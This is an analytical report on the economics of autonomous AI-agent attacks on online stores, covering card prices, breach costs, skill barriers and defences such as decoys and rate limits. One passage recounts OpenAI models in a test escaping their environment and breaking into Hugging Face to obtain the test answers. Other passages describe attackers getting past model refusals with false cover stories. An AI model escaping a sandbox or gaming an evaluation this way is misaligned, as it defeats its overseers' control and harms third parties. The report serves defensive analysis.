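Herley's point about turning access into money holds up better. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* explains why a stolen bank password is worth so little. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them, so a thief needs a "money mule", a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form the bank can't recover. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. The supply of mules therefore limits the number of thefts, and stealing more passwords does not help.

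Language models may lower some of these later costs. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that attackers had always had to choose between attacking a few targets thoroughly and many crudely, and that language models would let them do both. In one test on half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, a language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, with fewer false alarms. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

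Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a card number was worth more than $4.48. Stolen cards sell for more than that, and models have become much cheaper since then. So an agent can probably search a breached company's files at a profit, but someone still has to sell what it finds.

### What a stolen card sells for

The price of a stolen payment card depends heavily on its country. NordVPN's *Up for grabs* covers 50,705 stolen cards for sale in May 2025. A US card cost $11.51, a Canadian one $5.88 and a Japanese one $22.80, the highest price of any country. The global average was about $8, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Global Stolen Payment Card Average $8* (2025). SOCRadar's *2026 Dark Web Price Index* (2026) lists cards from roughly $5, while DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* puts a US card with its security code at $10 to $40.

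These are asking prices. NordVPN found that bundled cards were cheaper per card, so a thief with thousands to sell will usually get less for each. But card numbers from a skimmer are fresh and can include the security code, which makes them worth more than old database records. An average of $5 per card sold seems a reasonable assumption.

Some stolen cards never sell, so the estimates below assume that half of the captured cards do. NordVPN says that criminals prefer cards from their own country, because banks are more likely to flag payments from abroad, and that they test cards with tiny payments before using them. Crowdfund Insider attributes the high price of Japanese cards to low supply and strict fraud controls. The October operator's Japanese stores may therefore have offered the most valuable cards, but also the hardest to use. Outpost24's *Carding ecosystem* describes fewer fresh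 cards and falling profits in 2025, so the trade may also be shrinking.

If many criminals ran campaigns like October's, the additional cards would also push prices down. Herley expected prices to fall for anything that criminals steal in bulk, and SOCRadar thinks years of mass breaches have already lowered card prices. But NordVPN found that prices rose in most countries between 2023 and 2025, including by 38% in Australia, according to Cyber Daily's *Dark web markets* (2025). Both could be true if prices fell for years and then partly recovered when supply tightened. Recorded Future counted 142 million stolen cards posted for sale in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024, and about the same number given away by criminals.

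One campaign is too small to matter in a market of that size. If 20 of the 100 breached stores each yielded 2,200 cards, the total would be 44,000, or 0.03% of the cards posted for sale in 2025. Increasing the supply by 10% would take more than 300 such campaigns in a year.

It is hard to predict how far prices would then fall, but they can change quickly. Fortune (2020) reported that the median price of card data for use in physical shops fell from about $12.50 to $6.30 in six months, after the pandemic kept people at home and reduced demand. If prices halved again, attackers would need to steal twice as many cards from a store for the attack to be worthwhile.

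### How large a store has to be

Under the fuller accounting, the October campaign had to bring in about $8,000 to $79,000 to cover its costs and fees, or $80 to $790 per breach. The high case assumes that fees take half of the proceeds, the same share that one skimmer service described by Recorded Future takes from card sales. If one breach in five yields card data, each store that yields it has to bring in about $400 to $4,000 for the campaign to break even.

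If half of the captured cards sell, at $5 each, that means capturing 160 to 1,600 card payments. A skimmer that goes unnoticed for a month would collect that many at a store with about 5 to 50 orders a day. If 2% of visits end in an order (another assumption), such a store has 8,000 to 80,000 visits a month.

The next table applies the same assumptions to people. In the middle row, a person spends two hours on each store and gets into one in fifty, so each foothold costs $1,000 to $5,000. In the last row, each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds.

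| Who attacks | Takings needed from a store that yields cards | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents at $5 per attempt | $400 to $4,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| A person, two hours per store | $6,300 to $53,000 | 130,000 to 1.1 million |
| A person, $2,000 per attempt | $125,000 to $203,000 | 2.5 to 4.1 million |

The October operator's task described stores with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million. If those figures are monthly visits, agents could have attacked every store on the list at a profit, but none was large enough to justify a $2,000 attempt by a person. A quick human intruder might still have made money on some of them, especially if their time was worth little.

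Data on real skimmers suggests these amounts are realistic. Recorded Future found more than 10,500 skimmer infections active in 2025 and estimates that they compromised at least 23.4 million transactions, or about 2,200 per infection. Selling half of those cards at $5 each would bring in about $5,500, somewhat more than the $4,000 in the high case. But a few large stores probably account for much of the total, so the typical infected store may well yield too little to cover costs at the high end.

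Several intruders may also attack the same store. Herley argues, in a talk abstract carried by TV Worldwide, that independent attackers compete for the same victims and so reduce each other's returns. Under the assumptions above, a store with 200,000 visits a month would bring a skimmer's owner about $10,000. If intruders split that equally, 25 could break even at the low end of the cost range but only two at the high end.

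Intruders in the same store would rarely share the takings equally. Once a bank notices fraud on a card and cancels it, the other intruders' copies of its details are worthless, and one clumsy intruder can alert the store to all the others. The weakest stores attract the most competition, so intruders may succeed more often there but take less each time.

### Whether small shops are new targets

*AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026) attributes to NorForge the claim that such attacks make smaller online stores financially viable targets for the first time. It is doubtful that NorForge said this. Cross gives no quotation or link, and neither Radar Digital nor Reuters mentions small shops when reporting NorForge's cost estimate. The typical task that Snorre Fagerland translates is also evidence against the claim, since its minimum of 200,000 visits would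 exclude most small shops. Two smaller businesses were among the acknowledged victims, but Reuters does not say how small they were.

The claim could still be right, regardless of who made it. By the estimate above, a shop with five orders a day could be worth attacking if the operator's costs are low, and a shop with 50 orders a day could be worth attacking even if those costs are high. Shops of that size would not have been worth a careful human intruder's time.

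Criminals were already putting skimmers on thousands of stores a year, and an average of 2,200 compromised transactions suggests that many of the stores were modest, so small shops are not becoming worth attacking for the first time. Criminals could attack them cheaply when many stores shared a flaw. Recorded Future attributes a huge rise in infections in 2024 to a single vulnerability known as CosmicSting. A small shop without a widely shared flaw was much safer, because an attacker would have had to study its site individually, which has since become cheap.

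Cross also argues that failed attempts hardly matter at this price, but if each costs as much as a successful one, they account for about $45 of the $50.

Small shops are probably easier to break into than large ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the best people. But doubling the success rate to 20% would save the operator only $25 per breach, and the work after the break-in would cost the same.

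The share of breaches that yield card data matters more, and it may be lower at small shops because many of them leave the whole payment step to a payment company. If one breach in twenty yielded cards instead of one in five, the store would need four times as many visits to be worth attacking, or 32,000 to 320,000 a month, which would rule out many small shops.

A shop with few cards to steal might still pay a ransom to get its files or website back. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) argues that ransomware gangs have concentrated on large organizations because each attack took skilled people, and that automation makes smaller victims profitable. Its prototype used 23,000 tokens per run, which cost about $0.70. In October, $5 bought an estimated 270 million tokens, more than 10,000 times as many, so the prototype's run can't include a long search for a way in. The argument is plausible for an operator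 who already has access to a shop's systems, although negotiating with hundreds of small shops and collecting their payments would also take work.

An operator short of time has good reason to skip the smallest shops, even if attacking them would pay for itself. The October agents may have broken into stores faster than one person could exploit the access, and adding a shop that might bring in $400 would gain the operator nothing while there were still larger stores to exploit. That alone could explain the minimum of 200,000 visits.

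## How many more attackers can afford such a campaign

A campaign like October's takes money, skill and a willingness to commit the crime. Cheap tokens directly reduce only the money needed, and a lack of money probably never held most criminals back.

### What $5,000 bought before

Plenty of criminals could raise $5,000 before AI agents existed, but it could not buy nearly as much skilled work then. In late 2024, $5,000 would have nearly paid for two logins to company networks at access brokers' average asking price. Or it would have hired a professional tester for 83 hours at $60 an hour, enough for three or four stores at 23 hours each. The October operator got roughly 7,000 to 27,600 hours of agents' work for the same amount, depending on how soon the failed attempts ended.

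Criminals had already eased the shortage of skill by dividing up the work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how toolmakers began renting out their tools with customer support, while other groups specialized in getting into systems. A person with no hacking skill could already spend $5,000 on computer crime, but that would not have paid anyone to spend hours on each of 1,200 stores.

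An operator also doesn't need the full $5,000 at the start. At October's success rate, an operator who spends $110 has a 90% chance of at least one breach, and a profitable breach can pay for the next attempts.

Some operators avoid most of the cost. Pogorelec describes MONST3R-AI, the tool that runs on stolen AI keys. The buyer pastes in the keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. Its seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify that claim, and a finding does not necessarily give an attacker a way in. A reseller called CloseRouter listed input tokens for the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million, 95% below the official price of $1.12.

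An example shows why skill is a bigger barrier than money. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to attack online stores, 90% of them can raise the money and 5% have the skill. If money and skill are unrelated, 450 of them can act. Free tokens would raise that number only to 500, but tools that let 20% of the group do the work would raise it to 1,800. These percentages are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

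### How much skill the agents replace

One reason to expect many more attackers is that the October operator had to do so little. The instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the software was free and the agents worked without supervision. Fagerland sees this as a dramatic increase in the power of one malicious person. "It's a new world now," he told Reuters in a story carried by Claims Journal. A person working alone, at two hours per store, would have covered about a twentieth as many stores in the same time.

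Early in 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker of low to medium skill was breaking into firewalls at scale. Firewalls of the same model are much alike, so an attacker can reuse a method that works on one against many others. Online stores vary more, so attacking them takes more adapting, which the October agents apparently did by themselves.

AI agents can increase what one attacker can do without necessarily increasing the number of people able to attack. The October operator ran 14 panels and probably automated the selection of stores, which suggests some competence. The campaign could equally be the work of a newcomer or of an experienced criminal who used to do everything by hand.

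Better evidence on skill comes from Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco. Its researchers collected logs and instruction files that people had left behind while using AI tools, and judged how skilled several of those people were. They concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. Novices produced malware that worked but did little, and struggled to improve it, while skilled users built effective attack platforms. The models' safeguards stopped few people at either level.

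| Operator in the Talos cases | Skill | What AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Wrote the tool | Nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, but the model resisted later requests |
| Brazilian tester, possibly working with permission for some clients | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker as a developer | Ran more than 500 commands | About 1.9 million passwords tried at one site, none of which worked |
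| French-speaking credential thief | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate developer | Helped turn public research into a scanner and a harvesting tool | Data from 54 of 9,180 listed machines |
| Sender of bulk email | Intermediate to advanced with email, novice to intermediate developer | Built and ran most of the system | A working but unreliable system for checking millions of addresses |

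The table suggests that the people who gain most already have some of the necessary skills. The bulk mailer understood how email providers judge senders but could not have built the system alone. Similarly, a fraudster who sells card numbers bought from others could now try to steal them. Such people are more likely than complete beginners to become intruders, because they already know how to turn access into money.

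Most of the people in the Talos cases used AI to write programs or worked alongside it. Cairn requires less of its operator because it includes a method for dividing up an attack and keeping it going, so these cases may understate what a novice could do with it. Talos also describes Hephaestus, a private toolkit whose agents carried out attacks from reconnaissance to lasting access without human action, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its builder was probably not a novice, but someone who obtained a copy would need much less skill to use it.

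Hughes and colleagues are more skeptical. They analyzed nearly 98,000 AI-related discussion threads started on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025. Low-skilled members found little use for AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. The tools mostly helped people who could already program, and they used AI for ordinary tasks such as checking code for errors. The study is good evidence about the period it covers, but it ends well before the Cairn campaigns of 2026. It also concerns coding assistants far more than agents that attack on their own.

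### Who would want to

Many people who could run such a campaign would never do it. Hughes and colleagues point out that policing and well-paid legitimate technology jobs steer skilled people away from crime. They also found that beginners join hacking forums as much for company and status as for knowledge, so a tool that supplies the knowledge gives them only part of what they want.

The security company Sophos studied underground forums and found members divided over AI (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*). Some feared it would take work from people who write malicious programs by hand, while others thought executives were overreacting to the newest models. The strongest supporters and opponents led these discussions, and Sophos notes that some criminals may be testing the technology without posting about it.

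A breach of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users, according to Pogorelec. That gives a rough idea of how many people have at least shown an interest, though some were presumably researchers, journalists or curious teenagers. If 1% of the users went on to run a campaign with agents, there would be 190 new operators. The true share could easily be far smaller, because signing up for a chatbot takes a few minutes and carries little risk.

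Agents may also make people more willing to run a campaign by reducing the time it takes. A programmer with a job could not have attacked 1,200 stores by hand at weekends, but could perhaps supervise agents for an hour a day. The risk of prison stays the same, and for someone with a good salary to lose, it probably outweighs the time saved. That risk deters skilled people less in countries where there are few good jobs and the authorities have little interest in prosecuting crimes against foreigners.

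### Existing criminals doing more

Attacks can increase without any new attackers. Unit 42, which investigated the Cairn campaign, concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of exploitation but not its complexity. Zorz adds that operators' hours used to limit how many targets they could work on at once. Someone had also gathered passwords in advance, which suggests that the people involved already knew how to plan an intrusion.

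The size of the gain depends on how much the person still does. Over six weeks in the spring of 2026, a Russian-speaking extortion group called Aur0ra used the coding tool Cursor to help break into at least seven companies. Its hackers issued short commands, and Cursor's agent carried out operations and suggested what to try next. Gambit's Eyal Sela told Reuters that the tool probably made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". If speed were the only limit, they would have broken into about five companies in the same time without it.

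Two extra victims in six weeks is a small effect compared with October's twentyfold increase in coverage. The difference comes mainly from who directs each step. When a person has to read every reply and choose the next move, AI can shorten the work, but the person's hours still limit how much gets done. An operator whose agents choose their own next steps can run dozens of attempts at once. Sela's estimate is also a judgment based on 28 chat sessions, and the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, already an older model by that summer.

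Aur0ra was a gang with a ransom business and a site for publishing stolen data. CloudSEK, a Singapore security company that examined the same server, found that the group claimed at least 20 victims, but the company did not say how many of those intrusions involved AI. Faster break-ins did not solve the problem of getting victims to pay. At least one company that the hackers attacked with Cursor's help later appeared on the gang's site, which usually means that a victim refused to pay.

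TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, found a similar range of automation in three attacks on Japanese organizations, summarized in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In the most automated case, the open-source tool CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organizations in a short period in October. In the second, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model for planning and for writing tools. In the third, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to help write programs and scripts.

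The 44-agent platform took over most of the work in one of the three cases, while people did most of it in the other two, at least one of them with long experience. A count of "AI attacks" would treat all three operators alike despite this difference. According to TrendAI, AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

Forum statistics are also consistent with existing members changing topics, without any new members joining. Over the seven months that Bitsight studied, AI-related discussion on 16 forums grew by 45%, and mentions of agents and related topics grew by 67%. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Pogorelec reports that takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of that fall, and that some of it is attention shifting to other topics.

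### Counting the operators

The open Cairn panels give the most direct count of attackers. Fourteen of the likely malicious panels that Snorre found belonged to the main cluster, and Arghire puts the number of attackers at three or more. If Reuters's "about two dozen" panels means 24, and each of the ten outside the main cluster had a different owner, there were 11 operators, counting the main cluster as one. The panels therefore represent between three and 11 operators.

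Adding the other published cases gives a rough minimum for 2026.

| Investigator | Separate operators | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fagerland | 3 to 11 | Open Cairn panels |
| Gambit | 2 | The September retail campaign and Aur0ra |
| Unit 42 | 3 | The Cairn campaign, the ransomware attack and the campaign against more than 400 targets |
| Amazon | 2 | Firewalls and East Asian universities |
| SOCRadar | 1 | Payment providers |
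| TrendAI | 3 | Attacks on Japanese organizations |
| Talos | About 7 | Cases with a clearly malicious or abusive purpose |
| **Total** | **About 20 to 30** | |

Perhaps 12 to 20 of these operators let agents work largely on their own. This count may include some operators twice. The September and October operators both wrote in Chinese, attacked online retailers and used Cairn with a DeepSeek model. The October campaign began three days after Gambit exposed the September one. They could be the same person, or two people who found the same free software.

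The true number is certainly higher, because nearly all of these cases came to light through a mistake, and an operator who made no such mistake would be missing from the table. Gambit found both of its operators through exposed servers, TrendAI worked from three more exposed servers, and Talos used files that users had left behind.

Leaving Cairn without a login is weak evidence about an operator's skill at breaking in, because even a capable operator in a hurry could forget to add one. But the careful operators are out of sight and may well be more experienced, so the known cases could make the typical user of AI agents look less skilled than they are. At least one group did protect its panel. Zorz's article includes a picture from Unit 42 of a login page on the attackers' own Cairn server.

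The three to 11 operators Fagerland saw imply a total of 30 to 110 if one Cairn operator in ten leaves a panel open, and 300 to 1,100 if one in a hundred does. These totals exclude operators who use other software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers another such framework and its relatives, which suggests that the choice of tools has widened quickly.

Searches for open panels are also more likely to find large operators than small ones. If a search has a 10% chance of finding any one panel, it has a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴) of finding at least one of the 14 that belong to a large operator. Small operators would therefore make up a much larger share of all operators than of those found. The effect is weaker if an operator protects either all of their panels or none, because having more panels then adds less to the chance of being found.

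Counts of forum posts are much larger but harder to interpret. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. One seller can post the same advertisement hundreds of times, so the figure doesn't show how many people were involved.

Such totals can shrink greatly once the threads are checked, as happened with the forum collection that Hughes and colleagues used. A language model classed about 2,600 of the 98,000 threads as concerning AI-assisted coding or hacking. The researchers read those and judged about a fifth to be irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2,100 threads in just over three years, though the model may have missed others. When they extended the collection to July 2026, the full collection grew to about 175,000 threads, which means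 that AI-related threads were appearing about four times as fast as before. Part of that increase may come from a change in the forums covered.

### How few operators it would take

A small number of new operators could have a large effect. An operator who repeated the October campaign every three weeks would run about 17 campaigns a year. If each campaign made 100 breaches, and one breach in five yielded card data or a working skimmer, the operator would rob about 350 stores a year. Thirty such operators would match the more than 10,500 skimmer infections that Recorded Future counted in 2025.

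The operators would probably run short of targets before then. Thirty operators would need more than 600,000 store attempts a year, and the four countries may not have that many stores with the traffic the October operator wanted. They would attack the same sites repeatedly, interfere with one another and push down the price of cards. Hughes and colleagues describe such saturation as the last stage in the growth of a criminal technique, after its users have overcome barriers to entry such as skill and found a way to expand.

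Each operator would also have to exploit the access before it disappeared, which at two hours per breach is a full-time job by itself. As a result, many more operators may be able to afford the tokens than can profit from stores at any one time. Latecomers would have to find other kinds of targets or accept less money.

### What a state or a large gang still has

An attacker with $5,000 can now buy some of what makes a state's intelligence service or a large criminal gang "well-resourced". The full set of resources includes people who find previously unknown flaws, the ability to stay hidden, the patience to pursue one target for months, and information about the target that outsiders lack.

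| Resource | What a state or large gang can use | What about $5,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Salaried teams that stay with one target | Thousands of hours of agents' work, usually spread over many targets |
| Original flaws | Specialists who look for them, or money to buy them | An occasional discovery, but not on demand |
| Stealth | Custom tools and staff who know how to avoid notice | Very little |
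| Intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and earlier thefts | Public records, leaked passwords and whatever the agents find |

Persistent work now costs little and can uncover new flaws, as when Cairn agents found one in a medical program at an East Asian university. Hughes and colleagues write that new kinds of flaws rarely come from the criminal underground, because academics, security companies and governments have the money and skill for that research. A single discovery doesn't overturn this, but it shows that agents can sometimes find flaws that a criminal previously had to buy.

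Stronger models will probably supply the necessary skill more often. At the median price of $168 per attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's test, $5,000 pays for about 30 attempts on a hardened company network. The model used did original security research during the test. But a criminal would first have to get around OpenAI's safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

Attackers' money has bought much less stealth. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), another Unit 42 report, describes agents that used standard tools and left distinctive traces. At one university, the agents tried 30,000 username and password combinations, which is also easy to notice if anyone is watching. A thief may accept being detected and thrown out of one store because there are many others, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years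 cannot.

Agents can gather only some of the intelligence they need about a target. Talos reports that Hephaestus drew on paid services that collect leaked data and scan the internet. But agents cannot recruit an employee, and the shared passwords in Unit 42's case may have come from an employee or from an earlier theft.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a cyber-espionage group had used the company's coding assistant in attacks. Hughes and colleagues say the hackers used it to coordinate common open-source tools on a larger scale, not to invent new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal that mentioned a high failure rate. Less than a year later, an ordinary criminal with free software and a cheap model was apparently doing much the same thing to online stores.

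The high failure rate matters less to that criminal, who can move on to the next store. An intelligence service that needs one particular ministry's files can't make up for a failed attempt by breaking into a different one, so it still has reason to pay for skilled people.

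## What raises the cost of a breach for the attacker

An attack is profitable only when the success rate multiplied by the earnings from a breach exceeds the cost of an attempt. A defence can therefore keep more agents out, make each attempt more expensive, or leave a successful intruder with less to sell.

### Keeping more of the agents out

Patching known flaws, requiring stronger logins and taking systems off the public internet all lower the attacker's success rate. At $5 an attempt, a fall from 10% to 2% raises the cost per breach from $50 to $250. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on how much they earn from a breach.

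Under the earlier assumptions about stores, a working skimmer brings in $5,500 and one foothold in five leads to card data, so the average foothold brings in roughly $1,100. Fees could take half of that, and two hours of the operator's time at $50 an hour would cost another $100, leaving about $450.

| Success rate | Token cost per breach | Operator's profit on 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $40,000 |
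| 5% | $100 | $17,500 |
| 2% | $250 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $500 | Loss of $500 |

The fall in the success rate to 2% removes nine tenths of the profit. If tokens are the only cost, the operator loses money below a success rate of about 1.1%. If servers, screening and supervision bring the cost to $11 per attempt, that threshold rises to 2.4%. So a success rate of 2% would deter an operator who values their own time highly, but perhaps not one with few other ways to earn money.

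Extortion can pay far more than stolen cards. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. That was the asking price, but if one breach in 1,000 earned the lower sum, the average breach would be worth $1,500, and attacks would be profitable even if only one attempt in 300 succeeded. Better patching is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects such returns.

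A single store can't do much to deter attackers anyway, because the operator usually learns that it is well defended only after paying for the attempt. If half of the stores on a list cut their risk to 2% and the rest stayed at 10%, the average would be 6% and the cost per breach $83. The campaign would still go ahead, but the improved stores would suffer far fewer of the breaches. With five independent attempts a year, a store's chance of at least one breach would fall from 41% to 10%. (The real chances are probably lower, since an attempt that fails once is likely to fail again.)

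It is unknown how much any particular fix would lower the agents' success rate, but the weaknesses they exploit suggest where to start. According to Zorz, attackers in the Cairn campaign that Unit 42 studied got dozens of working logins at a standards body by guessing common passwords. They also got into a semiconductor company with a guessed password. Unit 42 concluded that patching, careful management of logins and fewer exposed systems still work. The firewall attacks that Amazon reported early in 2026 exploited similar weaknesses. OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) attributes more than 600 break-ins across 55 countries to weak passwords and management ports open to the internet.

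Patching doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has reported, like the one agents found in a medical imaging program. For such cases, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos recommends blocking the techniques that attacks have in common. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar argues that exploiting an unknown flaw will then trip the same control as exploiting a known one.

Attackers can also respond by paying for a better model, as those in Unit 42's case apparently did for targets that had resisted a cheaper one. Suppose a model costs $5 per attempt, and repairs cut its success rate from 10% to 2%. The cost of a breach rises from $50 to $250. If a model that costs $20 per attempt restores the 10% rate, a breach costs $200, still four times the original amount.

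### Making each attempt more expensive

Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, add little to the token bill because waiting uses no tokens. If every attempt took twice as long, the October operator would have needed to run about 110 attempts at once, instead of 55, to finish in three weeks. Doubling the estimated server costs would add $1.40 to $14 per breach.

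Rate limits are more useful for lowering the success rate, especially against password guessing. The Cairn agents that attacked an East Asian university made more than 30,000 guesses in a little over six hours. Under a limit of one guess a minute from each internet address, that many guesses would take three weeks from a single address, but an attacker with as many proxies as the November operator had could make them in about nine minutes. A limit on each account is harder to avoid. The agents had about 80 usernames, so they made roughly 375 guesses for each. At ten guesses an hour per account, that would take a day and a half, and locking each account after ten failures would stop the attack almost at once.

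Decoys use up the attacker's tokens. A decoy is a fake login page, file or server that no legitimate visitor has reason to touch, and an agent may spend hours investigating it. Cairn seems vulnerable to this because a project can continue until the model runs out of ideas. The agents at the university spent 22 hours on approaches that led nowhere, even though no one had set a trap for them.

At the October campaign's estimated rate of 22 to 85 cents an hour, a decoy that held an agent for an extra day would cost the attacker about $5 to $20. If every store had a decoy and the success rate stayed at 10%, the cost per breach would rise to between $100 and $250. It could be higher if one worker handled all the extra steps, because doubling the steps in the earlier 200-step illustration roughly triples the cost, from about 25 cents to 70 cents.

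If only one store in 100 had a decoy, though, the cost per breach would rise by at most $2. A hosting company that put decoys on thousands of sites could noticeably raise an attacker's costs. A shop that installs its own decoy mainly gets an alarm, because anything that touches the decoy is probably an intruder.

An operator can also cap spending on each attempt. With a $10 cap, a decoy would add at most about $5 to the normal cost, but the cap would also stop some long attempts that would have succeeded. Decoys could therefore lower the success rate even at stores that don't have them, if they lead operators to give up sooner everywhere.

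A decoy that an agent mistakes for a real foothold may cost the attacker even more, because the operator then has to spend time finding out that the access is worthless. That costs $2.50 if it takes 15 minutes at $10 an hour, or $100 if it takes two hours at $50 an hour, which is as much as the tokens for 20 attempts. Operators already seem to have more footholds than they have time to exploit, and false ones would take up some of that time.

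### Catching the intruder early

Detecting a break-in afterward lowers the value of the foothold. If the October operator meant to make money later, as Snorre Fagerland thinks, the delay gives stores time to find the intruder. If stores removed half the footholds before the operator used them, each remaining one would have cost $100 in tokens instead of $50.

A skimmer steals card details gradually, so finding it early prevents most of the theft. By the earlier estimates, a skimmer at a store with 200,000 visits a month (the minimum for October's targets) earns about $10,000 a month, or $330 a day, and the operator needs $400 to $4,000 to break even. To make the attack unprofitable, the store would therefore have to remove the skimmer within about 12 days if the operator's costs are high, and within little more than a day if they are low.

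Other thefts leave defenders less time to respond. Shao reports that an attacker with a developer's stolen token (a digital key) took full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours. An alarm left unread over the weekend until Monday morning would be too late to stop either theft.

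The best-documented case of existing alarms catching an AI intruder began as a test at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on two of its newer models to measure how well they could hack, and the models found that they could cheat by getting the answers to the test. McKerchar describes how they escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where the answers were stored. McKerchar calls the intrusion "loud", and detection systems already in place caught it.

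McKerchar expects stealth to remain difficult for AI because there is no large public collection of writing that teaches models how to stay hidden, and training on programming tasks does not reward them for avoiding notice. This is plausible, but OpenAI's models were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had told them to hide. An AI intruder told to hide might be harder to detect.

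Some attackers already use agents to evade detection. McKerchar mentions one who ran a dozen agents to test ways around software that monitors computers for malicious activity. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, covering more than 70 techniques, in days rather than weeks. Shao describes a campaign that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, in which agents checked whether security products had flagged the operators' malware and rebuilt it if they had. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, is more pessimistic than McKerchar and argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

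The October agents' long probing probably gave stores something to notice. Hugging Face had working alarms and people who responded to them. Many small stores have neither, so conspicuous activity may not increase an intruder's risk of being caught there.

### What model providers can do

The company that runs a model can refuse harmful requests, close accounts and check who its customers are. Refusals have been the weakest of these measures in the published cases. The extortion gang Aur0ra could almost always get past refusals by trying again with a cover story, according to an August report in Claims Journal (2026). In Unit 42's case, the attackers falsely claimed to have permission for their work, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused.

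A model can't easily tell an attacker's requests from legitimate ones, because professional testers ask for the same things and the model can't check whether a website's owner has agreed to the test. Stricter refusals would also hinder defenders. McKerchar reports that Hugging Face's staff struggled to investigate the intrusion with Western frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious code, and switched to an open-weight model.

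Closing an attacker's account raises the cost of a breach more if it happens quickly. Suppose a replacement account costs $20. If the provider closes an account after every ten attempts, that adds $2 to each attempt and raises the cost per breach from $50 to $70. If it closes the account after every attempt, a breach costs $250, not counting the work lost when an attempt stops halfway. Identity checks make replacements more expensive. If each new account required a $200 false identity, closing accounts after every ten attempts would also raise the cost per breach to $250.

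Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it used each case to improve its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one case, which concerned copying a model's abilities. But disruption can come late. By the time Anthropic disrupted their operation, the ShinyHunters suspects, whose agents did nearly all the work, had extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider.

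Monitoring is harder when business customers don't want the provider to keep their text. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system to combine automated misuse monitoring with a promise to retain no data. Stolen accounts are another problem, since an identity check on the owner does not stop a thief. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic began locking people out of their accounts after malware had captured their login sessions.

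Anthropic's monitoring would have done little to hinder the October operator if the agents ran on DeepSeek, because Anthropic can monitor only the use of its own models. It is not known whether Anthropic or DeepSeek acted against the operator. Misuse of DeepSeek's models was already public by then. In July, Poireault (2026) had reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that a Chinese-speaking attacker used them against Asian organizations.

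DeepSeek could have closed the account, but other hosts sell access to the same open-weight model, and at least one charges less. If every host had refused, the operator could have rented computers to run the model. Renting the four-chip machine priced earlier for three weeks would cost $92 per breach. The campaign would probably have needed more than one machine, but even four would cost less than $370 per breach. Someone who runs the model themselves can also retrain it to refuse less often.

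Providers can therefore do more to control access to the strongest models, which criminals can't download, than to make a campaign like October's more expensive. That advantage lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

### The store's own bill

A store can run the same kind of agent against its own systems, as the legitimate testers on some of the open Cairn panels did for their clients. The store pays no more for tokens than a criminal does, but it also has to read the results and fix the flaws the agent finds.

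The next table estimates a year of monthly tests. It values staff time at a professional tester's $60 an hour.

| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $60 | 12 tests at $5 |
| Reading and checking reports | $1,440 | Assumption: 2 hours a month |
| Repairs | $960 | Assumption: 2 flaws, 8 hours each |
| **Total** | **$2,460** | |

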